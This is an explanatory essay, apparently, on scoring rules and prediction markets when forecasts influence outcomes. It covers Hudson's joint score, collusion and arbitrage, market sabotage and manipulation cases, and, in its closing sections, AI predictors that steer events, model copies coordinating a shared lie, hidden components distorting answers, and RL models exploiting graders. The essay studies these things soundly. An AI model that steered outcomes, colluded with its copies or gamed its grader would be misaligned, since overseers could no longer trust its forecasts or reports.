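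The company could make honesty strictly best for every action by always choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. But slight noise in the reports could then make it choose a terrible action. It could instead choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable. Joint scores let the company rule out disastrous actions, whereas Chen and colleagues' method requires every action to have some chance of being chosen.

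An option such as "hire contractors" leaves open which firm to hire, and a forecast could influence that choice. The company can instead split its detailed options in half, ask for forecasts for each half, keep the better half and repeat until one option remains. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons. Hudson proves that this procedure preserves the incentives.

### Training a model against itself

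Hudson tested the joint score in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences usually took the actions whose forecasts looked best. Hudson trained another network to make the forecasts by minimising logarithmic loss. The training took account of how each forecast changed the principal's choice, so that manipulating that choice would reduce the loss.

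The joint score needs at least two forecasters, but Hudson trained only one model and scored it against itself. In one version, the opponent was an exact copy whose forecast Hudson treated as fixed during training. In the other, Hudson used dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. Two selections, called dropout masks, produce two slightly different forecasts from the same model. This avoids training a second model and keeps the two forecasters about equally capable. Hudson also used dropout in the ordinary training, so dropout can't explain the differences between the methods.

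Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the action the principal took, because the model steered the principal towards predictable actions. The model's accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level. With either joint score, both kept improving.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two joint scores with training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice, which removes the incentive to manipulate. Scoring against an exact copy had almost the same effect as removing the incentive. When two forecasts are identical, a change of action alters both scores equally, so the model learns only to forecast the chosen action better.

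The dropout version removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the incentive, but not over the exact copy. Hudson shows training curves and ranks the methods, but doesn't state how many times faster one was than another. Hudson suggests that dropout helps because, when two forecasts differ, the more accurate one gains if the principal takes the action in question, which gives the model an incentive to stop underselling that action.

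The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used quadratic scores or added more opponents. The simulation shows that the incentive works in a simple setting where the model can easily learn it. However, two dropout masks differ only by random noise, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one forecaster consistently knows more than another.

### When one forecaster knows more

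Suppose the engineer knows the true chances, 0.5 with contractors and 0.25 without, but the tester believes they are 0.4 and 0.45. If both report what they believe, the company hires contractors under the optimistic rule, and the engineer's expected score is (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01. If the engineer instead reports 0.44 for contractors, the company does not hire them, and the engineer's expected score is (0.45 − 0.25)² = 0.04. At $1,000 per unit, the lie raises the engineer's expected payment from $10 to $40 and leads the company to choose the worse option.

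The score now rewards a forecaster for steering the company towards whatever the rival understands least, rather than for predictability. The proof ruled this out by assuming that everyone knows the truth. Hudson looked for a score that would work with private information and came to doubt that one exists. One difficulty is that the company's choice reveals something about what the other forecasters know, so each forecaster wants to predict what will happen if the company chooses an action based on everyone's reports. Hudson conjectures that forecasters who repeatedly publish and revise their forecasts would come to agree. Nobody has proved this, and the forecasters might mislead one another in the early rounds.

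Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simpler way to use two forecasters. The principal asks one to recommend an action and pays that forecaster in proportion to how well the action turns out. The other forecasts the results of the recommended action and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. This works even if the two forecasters have different information.

Hudson replied that joint scoring doesn't require the principal to turn its values into a payment. Oesterheld answered that to set a payment, the principal would only have to judge the one result that occurred, whereas Hudson's method requires it to compare entire probability distributions. These can be enormous, and a forecaster might learn to make them look good to a human judge. Hudson considers it safer for a person to choose with the possible outcomes in view. The one clear advantage Oesterheld found in joint scoring is that it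 also works for principals who don't maximise expected value, but he thought this mattered little in practice.

The disagreement is partly about which task people do better. For the software company, judging whether a finished release went well is probably easier than comparing two long lists of possible outcomes. But payment by results, unlike a joint accuracy score, gives the adviser a reason to influence the judge afterwards.

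### Subsidies and sabotage

Oesterheld pointed out that the forecasters' scores must not be subsidised. A subsidised market pays traders for improving on a starting forecast, so the total they can earn depends on which action the company takes.

Suppose the company starts the market at 0.5 with contractors and 0.8 without. The forecast for contractors is already correct, so a trader can't earn anything if the company hires them. Correcting the other forecast to 0.25 would lead the company to hire them. If the trader instead lowers it only to just above 0.5, the company doesn't hire contractors and the trader earns about 0.55² − 0.25² = 0.24. The company makes the wrong choice because of a forecast that the trader knows is false. A fixed fee for taking part doesn't cause this problem, as long as it is the same whichever action the company takes.

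Forecasters who can affect the event cause a different problem. Hudson notes that joint scoring removes any reward for making the world more or less predictable, because a change that makes everyone's forecasts better or worse cancels out. It doesn't remove the reward for a change that only one forecaster knows about. One reader of Hudson's proposal gave the example of a forecaster who bribes a leading presidential candidate to withdraw after rival forecasters have predicted that the candidate will win.

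The engineer could do something similar. Suppose everyone expects a 0.9 chance of shipping on time, and the engineer secretly holds back code until the chance is 0.1. Under separate quadratic scores, the engineer gains nothing, because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally predictable. Under the joint score, the engineer reports 0.1, the others report 0.9, and the engineer expects (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64, or $640. Joint scoring therefore rewards sabotage that the ordinary payment didn't. Hudson's answer was that predictive models can by default only make predictions. That protects a principal who uses isolated models, but the risk remains when the forecasters also write the code.

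### How a group can gain for certain

The equilibrium argument applies to one forecaster at a time. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, studied forecasters who agree on their reports in advance and share the payments. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a 0.2 chance of happening, another believes 0.8, and each receives a separate quadratic score. If they report honestly, their losses add up to 0.68 whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.5, the total is 0.50. They gain 0.18 without risk and can divide it so that both are better off.

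Chun and Shachter call this arbitrage. They prove that for yes-or-no events, every strictly proper score allows it whenever members of a group disagree. Under the quadratic score, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so forecasters who believe 0.4 and 0.6 would gain only a ninth as much. The forecasters needn't know about the arrangement. A website could collect their forecasts, submit the average as each person's forecast, pay each person what their own forecast would have earned, and keep the difference.

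A principal who plans to take the plain average loses little, since the average stays the same. But the principal can no longer see that the forecasters disagreed, learn which of them is more accurate, or infer their original beliefs from the reports. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three forecasters who believe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 are certain to gain by all reporting the same number, anywhere from 0.546 to 0.637.

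Joint scoring doesn't prevent this. Chun and Shachter analysed an older score that subtracts the average of the whole panel, including the forecaster's own score. This older score equals Hudson's multiplied by (n − 1)/n for n forecasters, so the same theorem applies to both. Any group of two or more forecasters, short of the whole panel, can gain from its members' disagreements. If the forecasters who believe 0.2 and 0.8 share a panel with one other colleague and both report 0.5, they are certain to gain 0.09 between them, and the colleague loses 0.09. On a large panel, a group's total gain is largest when it includes half the members.

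### Payments that rule out a certain gain

With two forecasters, paying each the difference between their scores rules out arbitrage, because their payments always sum to zero. Arbitrage is harder to prevent in larger panels. In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) designed a strictly proper payment that works if all reports stay some distance from 0 and 1. But with five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, they estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³. Scaling the payments down would leave forecasters with almost nothing at stake when the average report is near 0.5.

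Freeman and colleagues also propose paying everyone the score of the median report. A group can gain only by moving the median, and any move lowers the payment under at least one outcome. But a forecaster whose report isn't near the middle can often misreport without affecting the payment. Good and bad forecasters also earn the same, so Freeman and colleagues add a bet that pays each forecaster who favoured the correct side of 0.5.

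Neyman and Roughgarden found a payment that is strictly proper for all reports. For m forecasters, each receives

own quadratic score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average report) + α × (probability that average gave to the actual outcome),

where α is a number that the principal chooses, either below zero or above a certain size. The first two terms make a group's total payment depend only on the sum of its members' reports. The last term ensures that changing this sum lowers the total under at least one outcome, so no group can be certain of a gain.

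This solution brings back the stake that Hudson's score removed. If everyone reports the same true probabilities, each forecaster's expected payment is the sum of the squared probabilities multiplied by 1 − (m − 1)² + α. The sum is larger for more predictable events, and with three or more forecasters, no permitted value of α makes the multiplier zero. The forecasters therefore prefer either predictable actions or unpredictable ones, as expected from Hudson's uniqueness theorem.

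A payment that prevents forecasters from guaranteeing a gain by coordinating their reports can still let them expect one. If every forecaster believes 0.5, each expects to earn more under Neyman and Roughgarden's payment when they all report 1. With three forecasters, each expects to gain 1.5, on a scale where a single quadratic score runs from −1 to 1.

Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, tries to prevent forecasters from gaining by coordinating their reports. The mechanism divides them into random pairs and pays each the difference between their own score and their partner's. Averaged over all possible pairings, this payment equals Hudson's joint score. The proof covers only agreements between partners, but forecasters in different pairs can also coordinate. If two of four forecasters believe 0.2 and 0.8 and both report 0.5, together they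 gain nothing when they are partners and 0.18 when they aren't, for an average gain of 0.12.

### Copies of the same model

Near-identical copies of one model can lie together without lowering their expected scores, even though they share the same information, as Hudson's theorem requires, and disagree so little that arbitrage gains them almost nothing. In the last row of the earlier table, the engineer and the tester both undersell the contractors and both expect zero, as they would if they were honest. Edwards finds the same for random pairs, where forecasters with one shared belief earn zero whatever they jointly report.

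Scoring forecasters against one another discourages lying because a forecaster can profit by telling the truth when its rival lies. If the engineer's copy lies about contractors, the engineer expects to earn $90 by telling the truth. Against an honest rival, an engineer who wanted to keep the contractors out would have to claim more than 0.5 for going without them, at an expected cost of at least $62.50. But two copies that receive the same question and compute the same answer will both tell the truth or both lie. A copy that takes this into account expects to earn nothing either way, so even a tiny outside stake could decide what it reports.

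Hudson's argument works if each copy treats the other's report as fixed, and Hudson regards ensuring this as an open problem. The training in the experiments did treat the opponent's forecast as fixed, so it rewarded a model for being more truthful than its copy. This doesn't show how a more capable model would reason about its copies after training. The company could make a shared lie less likely by using separately trained models, but they would have different information, and that difference would again reward steering and make arbitrage profitable.

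## Markets whose traders can act on the event

Hudson guarded against sabotage by using forecasters that can only forecast. A company that opens a prediction market to its staff doesn't have this protection, because some of the traders write the code and can therefore affect the outcome.

### What a market pays for causing a delay

Many prediction markets use a payment rule that Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes. The market always shows one current forecast, and anyone may replace it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic score, a trader who moves the probability of an event from p to r earns

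- b ln(r/p) if the event happens
- b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't

where b is a number that the market's operator chooses. The trader has no control over the old forecast's score, so a trader who takes part only once does best by moving the forecast to his or her own belief.

In practice, people usually buy contracts rather than enter forecasts. A computer program called a market maker sells contracts that pay $1 each and raises the price as it sells them, so that the profits match the formulas above. By 2010 this was the standard market maker for prediction markets, used by companies including Yahoo! and Microsoft (Chen and Pennock 2010, *Designing Markets for Prediction*).

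Suppose that b is $100 and the market gives a late release a probability of 0.1, which is correct. The engineer buys 679 contracts on "late" for $450, which raises the price to 0.99, and then holds back the code. The contracts pay $679, so the profit is $229. As the final price approaches 1, the profit approaches b ln(1/p), or $230. The engineer therefore gains from sabotage if they would accept less than that amount to do it, given the risk of getting caught. If holding back code raised the chance of a delay only to 0.9, the engineer would do best to stop buying when the price reached 0.9, for an expected profit of $176.

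| Market's probability of a delay | Reward for making a delay certain | Reward for making an on-time release certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $69 | $69 |
| 0.1 | $230 | $11 |
| 0.01 | $461 | $1 |

A forecaster paid separately for accuracy gained as much from a chance of 0.1 as from a chance of 0.9. A market pays traders only for improving on the previous forecast, so it pays most for the outcome that the other traders least expect, which is a delay when a project is going well.

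The company pays only part of the engineer's profit. Hanson shows that the operator's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between. If this market opened at 0.5, the company loses at most b ln 2, or $69. The other $161 comes from the traders who had, correctly given what they knew, lowered the probability of a delay from 0.5 to 0.1.

The company could choose a smaller b, which reduces the reward for sabotage and the reward for honest information in the same proportion. Chen and Pennock, who call the choice of b "more art than science", add that a few trades can move the price dramatically if b is small, while even heavy trading hardly moves it if b is large.

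### Payments that never reward harm

Shi and colleagues call a payment principal-aligned if it never gives a trader a reason to harm the principal. They worked out which proper scoring rules are principal-aligned when each person trades once. A company that wants to ship on time can make its payments principal-aligned by adding a large enough bonus for an on-time release, as in the earlier example with a single forecaster.

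The size of the bonus follows from a short calculation. Suppose the market uses quadratic scores at $1,000 per unit, and a trader moves the probability of an on-time release from r₀ to r. The trader then earns

$2,000 × (r − r₀)

more if the product ships on time than if it ships late. If r is below r₀, this amount is negative and the trader profits from a delay. It is lowest when r is 0, so a bonus of $2,000 × r₀ for shipping on time is just enough to remove the incentive in every case. A trader who finds the price at 0.5 needs a bonus of $1,000.

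The bonuses make the market much more expensive for the company. In the ordinary market, each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so most of the payments cancel. If the market opens at 0.5, the company loses at most $250, whether one person trades or 20 do. The bonuses don't cancel, so if 20 people trade and each finds a price near 0.5, the company must promise them about $20,000 in total.

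Shi and colleagues prove that no principal-aligned mechanism can avoid this growth. With n traders, its worst-case cost is on the order of n times that of a mechanism without this property. Chen and Pennock explain that each trader must gain more from the outcome the principal wants than they could win by preventing it. A similar result holds when the principal is unsure of its own preferences or the traders can take only certain actions.

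Only people who could cause a delay need the bonus, but the company may not know who they are. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) also points out that this line of work leaves out principals who use the forecast to make a decision. A company that used the market to decide whether to hire contractors would also face the problem of traders steering that decision.

### When several traders can act

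A trader who wants to delay the product may face another who wants to speed it up. Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled a market on whether a project will meet its deadline, in which every trader can help or hinder the project at some personal cost. Traders who are more optimistic than the market buy contracts on success and then work towards it. Pessimists bet on failure and get in the way. Each trader keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more equals

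(trader's belief − market price) ÷ trader's aversion to risk,

with a negative result meaning effort against the project.

Suppose the price is 0.20 and two equally cautious traders put the event's probability at 0.41 and 0.08, which differ from the price by 0.21 and 0.12. If the cost of extra effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, the optimist works about 1.8 times as hard to cause the event as the pessimist does to prevent it. More than half of the optimist's work then only offsets the pessimist's, and the company gains nothing from that portion or from the pessimist's work.

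With two such traders, the effort that remains after the market opens always moves the project's probability of success towards one half, though not past it. This is because the same effort changes a probability near one half more than one near zero or one, so the trader whose belief is closer to one half has more to gain from it. The model assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price. Ottaviani and Sørensen left later researchers to measure how much this happens in real firms.

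Traders who share control of the outcome may also end up working together. In the model Chakraborty and Das analysed, the market itself gives them an incentive to do so, without any need for an agreement. To apply the model to the company, suppose Alice and Bob are engineers who each build half of the product. A contract pays $1 if both halves are on time, 50 cents if only one is, and nothing if neither is. Each engineer has private information about their own half. The market opens at 50 cents, Alice trades first, and Bob may or may not trade after her. They then decide whether to deliver on time. If Bob hasn't traded, he does whatever he would have done without the market.

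Suppose b is $100 and Alice raises the price to 0.8. She now profits from a high outcome, so Bob can infer that she will deliver on time. He has two sensible choices:

- raise the price to 1 and deliver on time, which earns $100 × ln(1/0.8), or $22
- lower the price to 0.5 and deliver late, which also earns $22

Bob would have earned more by delivering on time if Alice had stopped below 0.8, and more by delivering late if she had gone above it. So 0.8 is the highest price at which he will still deliver on time. When he does, Alice earns $47 and Bob earns $22, for a total of $69, the most the company can lose.

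Their private information hardly matters. If Alice thinks Bob's half is more likely to be late than on time, she lowers the price to 0.2 instead. If Bob then trades, both deliver late for the same profit, even if both could have finished on time. The final price predicts the outcome perfectly because the two traders chose the outcome to match it, so anyone who judged this market by its accuracy would trust it completely.

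The model also has an equilibrium in which Alice's price is informative, but only when Bob is very unlikely to trade. Alice then can't count on his cooperation, so she predicts what he will do and sets the price to her best estimate of the outcome. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, give an example with quadratic scores in which Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's information is favourable. If Bob has more than about a 5% chance of trading, Alice invites him to collude instead of predicting.

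Half the control over an outcome is a large share. Chakraborty and Das expect the incentive to be weak when each person has only a small effect, as in a large election. A software release, which a few engineers can delay, is closer to their model.

### Moving the price to mislead readers

An engineer who bets on a delay and then causes it makes money in the market. A manager who wants the project to look healthy may be willing to lose money on trades, because the manager gains from influencing people who read the price.

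Suppose the true chance of shipping on time is 0.3, the market price is also 0.3, and the manager pushes it up to 0.9. With b at $100, the manager's expected loss is $103. The next informed trader can expect to earn the same $103 by moving the price back. Nobody can profit this way from the engineer's price, because the engineer has made it accurate.

A manipulator's losses are other traders' gains, so a manipulator gives people more reason to investigate the event and trade on what they find. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea modeled this effect in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009). In their model, when traders don't know what price the manipulator wants, the market can be more accurate on average than it would be without the manipulator.

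The argument holds only if other traders can get the information, have enough money to act on it, and can tell a misleading trade from an informed one. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues studied cases where the last condition may fail. If everyone knows that a trader has an outside interest in the price, that trader may have to make a costly trade to be believed, but the price can still reflect private information. If the others are unsure whether the interest exists, and it would be large if it did, they cannot trust the trader's trades.

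Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some traders an incentive to distort the price, and the others adjusted their offers enough to keep it as accurate as before. In 2013, Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter found that manipulators with plenty of money, whose only aim was to manipulate, could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. In 2022, Lawrence Choo, Todd Kaplan and Ro'i Zultan found that the mere suspicion of manipulation led decision-makers to neglect useful prices. Teschner et al., in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested markets whose prices determine a decision and concluded that manipulation may be less of a problem there than feared. If so, a principal does better to always take the action that looks better than to choose partly at random.

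The difference between the first two experiments fits the theory, since informed traders can correct a price only while they can afford to. But the traders in such experiments are usually students betting on something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn, and researchers can seldom run more than a few markets.

Traders have tried many times to manipulate real markets. Politicians have bet on themselves in the hope of looking stronger, and Rothschild and Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, found signs that a single large trader had manipulated a market on the 2012 US presidential election. It is hard to tell whether an attempt worked, because nobody knows what the price would have been without it.

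### Random trades in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, got around this problem by randomizing their trades. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations at the time. They assigned each market to one of three groups with equal probability. In the first group they bought "yes" contracts until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought "no" contracts until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They then compared the average prices in the first two groups.

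| Time since the trade | Gap between the raised and lowered prices |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 percentage points |
| 7 days | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Other traders undid a quarter of the effect in the first week but only another 6% of it in the next three weeks. After 60 days, more than half remained. These trades contained no information, so the result contradicts the common view that other traders quickly reverse any manipulation.

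Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a model of cautious traders. A trader who thinks the price is 5 points too high will bet against it, but only up to the risk they are willing to take. In a simulated market with 11 traders who never changed their minds, the price recovered only about 40% of the way. Recovery was weaker when traders treated the price as evidence and moved their beliefs towards it, and the price never recovered when they adopted it as their belief.

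Busier markets recovered faster. Those with at least the median number of traders undid 33% of the change in a week, compared with 17% for the others. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could consult another estimate, undid 47%, compared with 23% for the rest. Neither difference was quite statistically significant at the 5% level, but a similar difference between markets with more and less trading in the previous 24 hours was. Even among the quarter of markets with the most traders, a clear effect remained after a week.

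An earlier field experiment found almost no lasting effect. Colin Camerer reported in 1998 that he had placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and withdrawn them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Races are frequent and bettors probably agree roughly on what the odds should be, which makes a false price easier to recognise. Traders have less to compare a price with when the question is about a war or a new technology.

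Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets with changes of 4 points, spending an average of $15.72 per trade. The gap between the two groups shrank, perhaps faster than in the first experiment, but remained six days later.

These markets were small. In the main experiment, the average market had 27 traders when the researchers placed their bet, and the researchers skipped any market where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than about $2 in play currency. The results are therefore weak evidence about markets where people trade millions of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a change of the same size would last longer there, because reversing it would cost more, but nobody has tested this. A company's internal market, however, may well have about 27 traders.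 If the company cancels a launch whenever the probability of a serious fault reaches 0.3, a lasting push from 0.27 to 0.32 is enough to change the decision.

Each of the researchers' trades was also a single push of a fixed size. A determined manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the amounts, so Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger. But a very large push might fail because other traders would find the new price implausible.

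### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The two largest prediction market companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, now offer contracts on many events that a few people control or know about in advance. The best-documented recent cases concern inside knowledge. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes two prosecutions:

- Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, pleaded not guilty in April 2026 to charges over Polymarket bets on the success of the US raid against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.
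- In May, prosecutors charged a Google employee with fraudulently making more than $1 million from Polymarket bets on what people were searching for on Google.

Traders on Kalshi also predicted the winner of the television contest *Survivor* with remarkable accuracy. The programme airs months after filming, so many people know the result before the audience does.

An insider who trades on private knowledge without acting on the event makes the price more accurate, which is the purpose of a prediction market. The other traders lose money to the insider, and whoever needed the secret kept may also be harmed. For example, a sudden rise in the price of a contract on a military raid could warn the raid's targets.

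Some traders can change the event as well as predict it. ABC News reports that Kalshi suspended three candidates for the US Congress for betting on their own races. Candidates can easily lose on purpose, though they can't ensure a win. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports that experts think such bets could lead to disaster. Anyone with a match can start a fire, and a bet on one pays the most when other traders consider it unlikely.

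Contracts on what someone will say take even less effort to influence. *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (Masnick, 2026) describes a promotional video in which a student appeared to win $100,000 on whether President Trump would publicly say the word "McDonald's". The speaker can settle such a contract by saying one word. In a market with b at $100 and a price of 0.1, saying it would be worth $230 to a speaker who had bet on it. These examples show how easily some traders could act on an event, but they don't show that anyone has sabotaged one for a bet.

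Traders may also change the measurement that settles the contract instead of the event itself, as the banks that reported Libor could. To make this harder, Polymarket now settles contracts on seven cryptocurrencies by an average price over a period of time, according to Carter (2026) in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*. If a contract depends on the price at a single moment, a trader needs to raise the price only at that moment. To raise a one-hour average by 1%, the trader must keep the price 1% higher for the whole hour or 60% higher for one minute.

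Weather contracts depend on instruments, which are easier to interfere with than the weather. Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that Kalshi now uses data from The Weather Company to settle some of these contracts. Trading in Kalshi's climate and weather markets is on course to reach $1.1 billion a year, so the readings are worth a lot of money to some traders. Other platforms let their users decide what happened. Chakraborty and Das give the example of Augur, where people called reporters vote on the outcome of a contract and may also have bet on it. A reporter with a bet is in the same position as Alice or Bob, even if no one can control the event itself.

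The US Commodity Exchange Act allows registered exchanges, such as Kalshi, to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The exchanges do much of the daily enforcement themselves, but ABC News reported in May 2026 that Congress was threatening a crackdown. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026. It bars salaried campaign staff from its election markets and compares traders' names with the campaigns' official payment records. Its head of enforcement says this has prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading.

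These checks work best when a public record connects the trader to the event. They are less likely to catch a friend who trades on an insider's behalf or a stranger who interferes with an instrument.

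## How training can give a component a stake

Unlike the traders in those markets, who wanted money, the parts of a trained AI system own nothing. But training strengthens some parts and weakens others, which can work much like a payment. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored this idea in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine that answers questions about the future and learns from its errors. Its answers soon begin to shape events, such as when stocks rise because it says they will.

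Two of the dangers in the story come from opposite incentives. A machine scored on its total error does best in a predictable world, and one passage describes endless oppression as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". But if the machine's parts compete like traders, a part gains most by predicting an outcome the others don't expect and then causing it. Another passage is narrated by a cluster of connections inside the machine. The cluster thinks strategically and sometimes distorts the machine's answers, but training leaves it in place because it is useful the rest of the time.

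*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* looks for these dangers outside fiction. It lists several forecasts that changed events and several cases of people manipulating markets. Its only example of a prediction system making the world more predictable is the introduction of permanent surnames, which helped states count and tax people. The author asks readers for more examples.

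The strategic cluster in the story survives because it was useful in the past, as a rich trader can survive a bad trade. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, gives no credit for past usefulness. It measures the error on some examples, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect that error, and adjusts all the connections to reduce it. If the cluster distorts an answer during training, the next update weakens whatever produced the distortion, even if the cluster was helpful before. The distortion is much more likely to survive if it never appears in training.

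### Whether a predictor would look for self-fulfilling answers

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Maxwell imagines a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued but realises that saying so would bring the price down, and so looks for a column that will still be true after investors read it. Ordinary learning algorithms don't include this extra search step. A predictor may have data about a machine called Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that machine like anything else in the world, and it can't use its own answer as an input before producing it.

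In the comments, Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. A network that treats itself as just another object has to store its method of prediction twice, once to make forecasts and once to describe itself. Using one copy for both would be simpler. Maxwell answered that a compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own source code.

Lukas Finnveden traced much of the disagreement to the training data. If engineers train the machine on a fixed list of past situations and outcomes, its forecasts can't change the outcomes, so training doesn't favour a predictor that takes its influence into account. If they let the machine forecast real events and then train it on what happened, a predictor that finds self-fulfilling answers makes fewer errors. Finnveden added that engineers might train the machine on outcomes its forecasts can affect while believing they were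 using fixed data.

The earlier example, in which the event's probability is 0.2 plus half the published forecast, shows the difference. Suppose the engineers train a model on a record of what happened while the forecast was 0.4. The event happened 40% of the time, so answering 0.4 has an average quadratic loss of 0.24, answering 0 has a loss of 0.40, and training favours 0.4. Suppose they instead release two models in separate cities, one answering 0.4 and the other 0. The event then happens 40% of the time in the first city and 20% in the second. The losses are 0.24 and 0.20, so keeping the model with the lower loss favours the false answer of 0.

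| Kind of training | What earns credit | Does influence on events earn credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on fixed data | Accuracy on outcomes already recorded | No |
| Repeated retraining on new data | Accuracy on outcomes that followed earlier forecasts | Not within one update, but the forecasts can drift towards self-fulfilling ones |
| Selection among released models | Each model's score in the world | Yes |
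| Reinforcement learning | Whatever reward followed an output | Yes, if the reward depends on the events |

Vanessa Kosoy gave an example of the drift in another comment on Maxwell's post. A predictor estimates the chances of two outcomes, A and B, and announces one of them at random in those proportions. An announcement of A comes true 99% of the time, and an announcement of B always does. The predictor assumes that its announcements have no effect. Suppose it starts at even odds and the engineers repeatedly retrain it on long runs of new data. B happens 50.5% of the time in the first run, so the predictor announces B slightly more often in the next. The share of A shrinks by 1% with each retraining and falls below 1% after about 390 retrainings. The predictor ends up announcing only B and is always right, although no part of it had a stake in B.

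Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, accepts that a predictor without special knowledge of itself can reach self-fulfilling forecasts. This can happen if the predictor treats some other machine as always right. It then adjusts its predictions until the forecast it expects from that machine matches the events it expects to follow. Maxwell suggests asking what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast, an approach similar to the counterfactual oracle.

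Maxwell gave the prize, raised to $110, to a commenter called Bunthut for a stranger case. Suppose the predictor is a metal box on its owner's desk, and it falsely believes that the box always makes the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a century. A low answer would make the owner neglect the digital records and buy paper and paperclips instead. The predictor expects the box to give the lowest answer that would come true, so it gives that answer as the accurate one, and its belief about the box becomes correct. Bunthut doesn't explain how training would produce this belief.

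### Selection that reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which algorithms exploit their influence on their own data. They call an incentive hidden when the learner doesn't act on it. In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the honest predictions are 0 and 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number reduces this to about 1.25, because the misreport adds 0.25 and making the first number predictable removes 1.

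Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, because each update depends only on the current round, in which a prediction above 0.5 is worse. The researchers then added population-based training, which tunes learning algorithms by running many learners side by side and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, learners often failed, although the measure of success hadn't changed. More frequent selection also made failures more common.

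The second test was a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next. The researchers set the algorithm to maximise only the current reward, so it should have defected, and it did until they added selection among agents. Selecting after every round was enough to change this, even though selection was then based on a single round's reward, just as the agent's objective was. Their explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperators tend to have higher scores. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward for each action, can pick up the same correlation without any selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

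Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each round. The benefit of steering then goes to the next learner to arrive. Because selection compares learners with one another, helping a rival gives the learner that steered no advantage. Hudson's joint score relies on the same principle. Context swapping brought the results of both tests nearly back to normal, although agents in small populations with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

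It didn't work in their third experiment, a simulated news service. Users who saw an article became more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the articles they were shown left. With population-based training, the recommender learned faster and predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were of one type. The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can amplify them, but not how strong they are in real life. Selection increased the change in users only for recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, and reduced it for weaker ones. If that pattern is general, a test on a weak model could miss the problem.

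### Reinforcement learning and the grader

Developers usually train large language models to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This rewards anything that raises an answer's score, including unintended effects on the grader.

In 2026 researchers began to measure which habits this spreads. Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework for doing so, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

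change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with the growth factor ÷ average growth factor,

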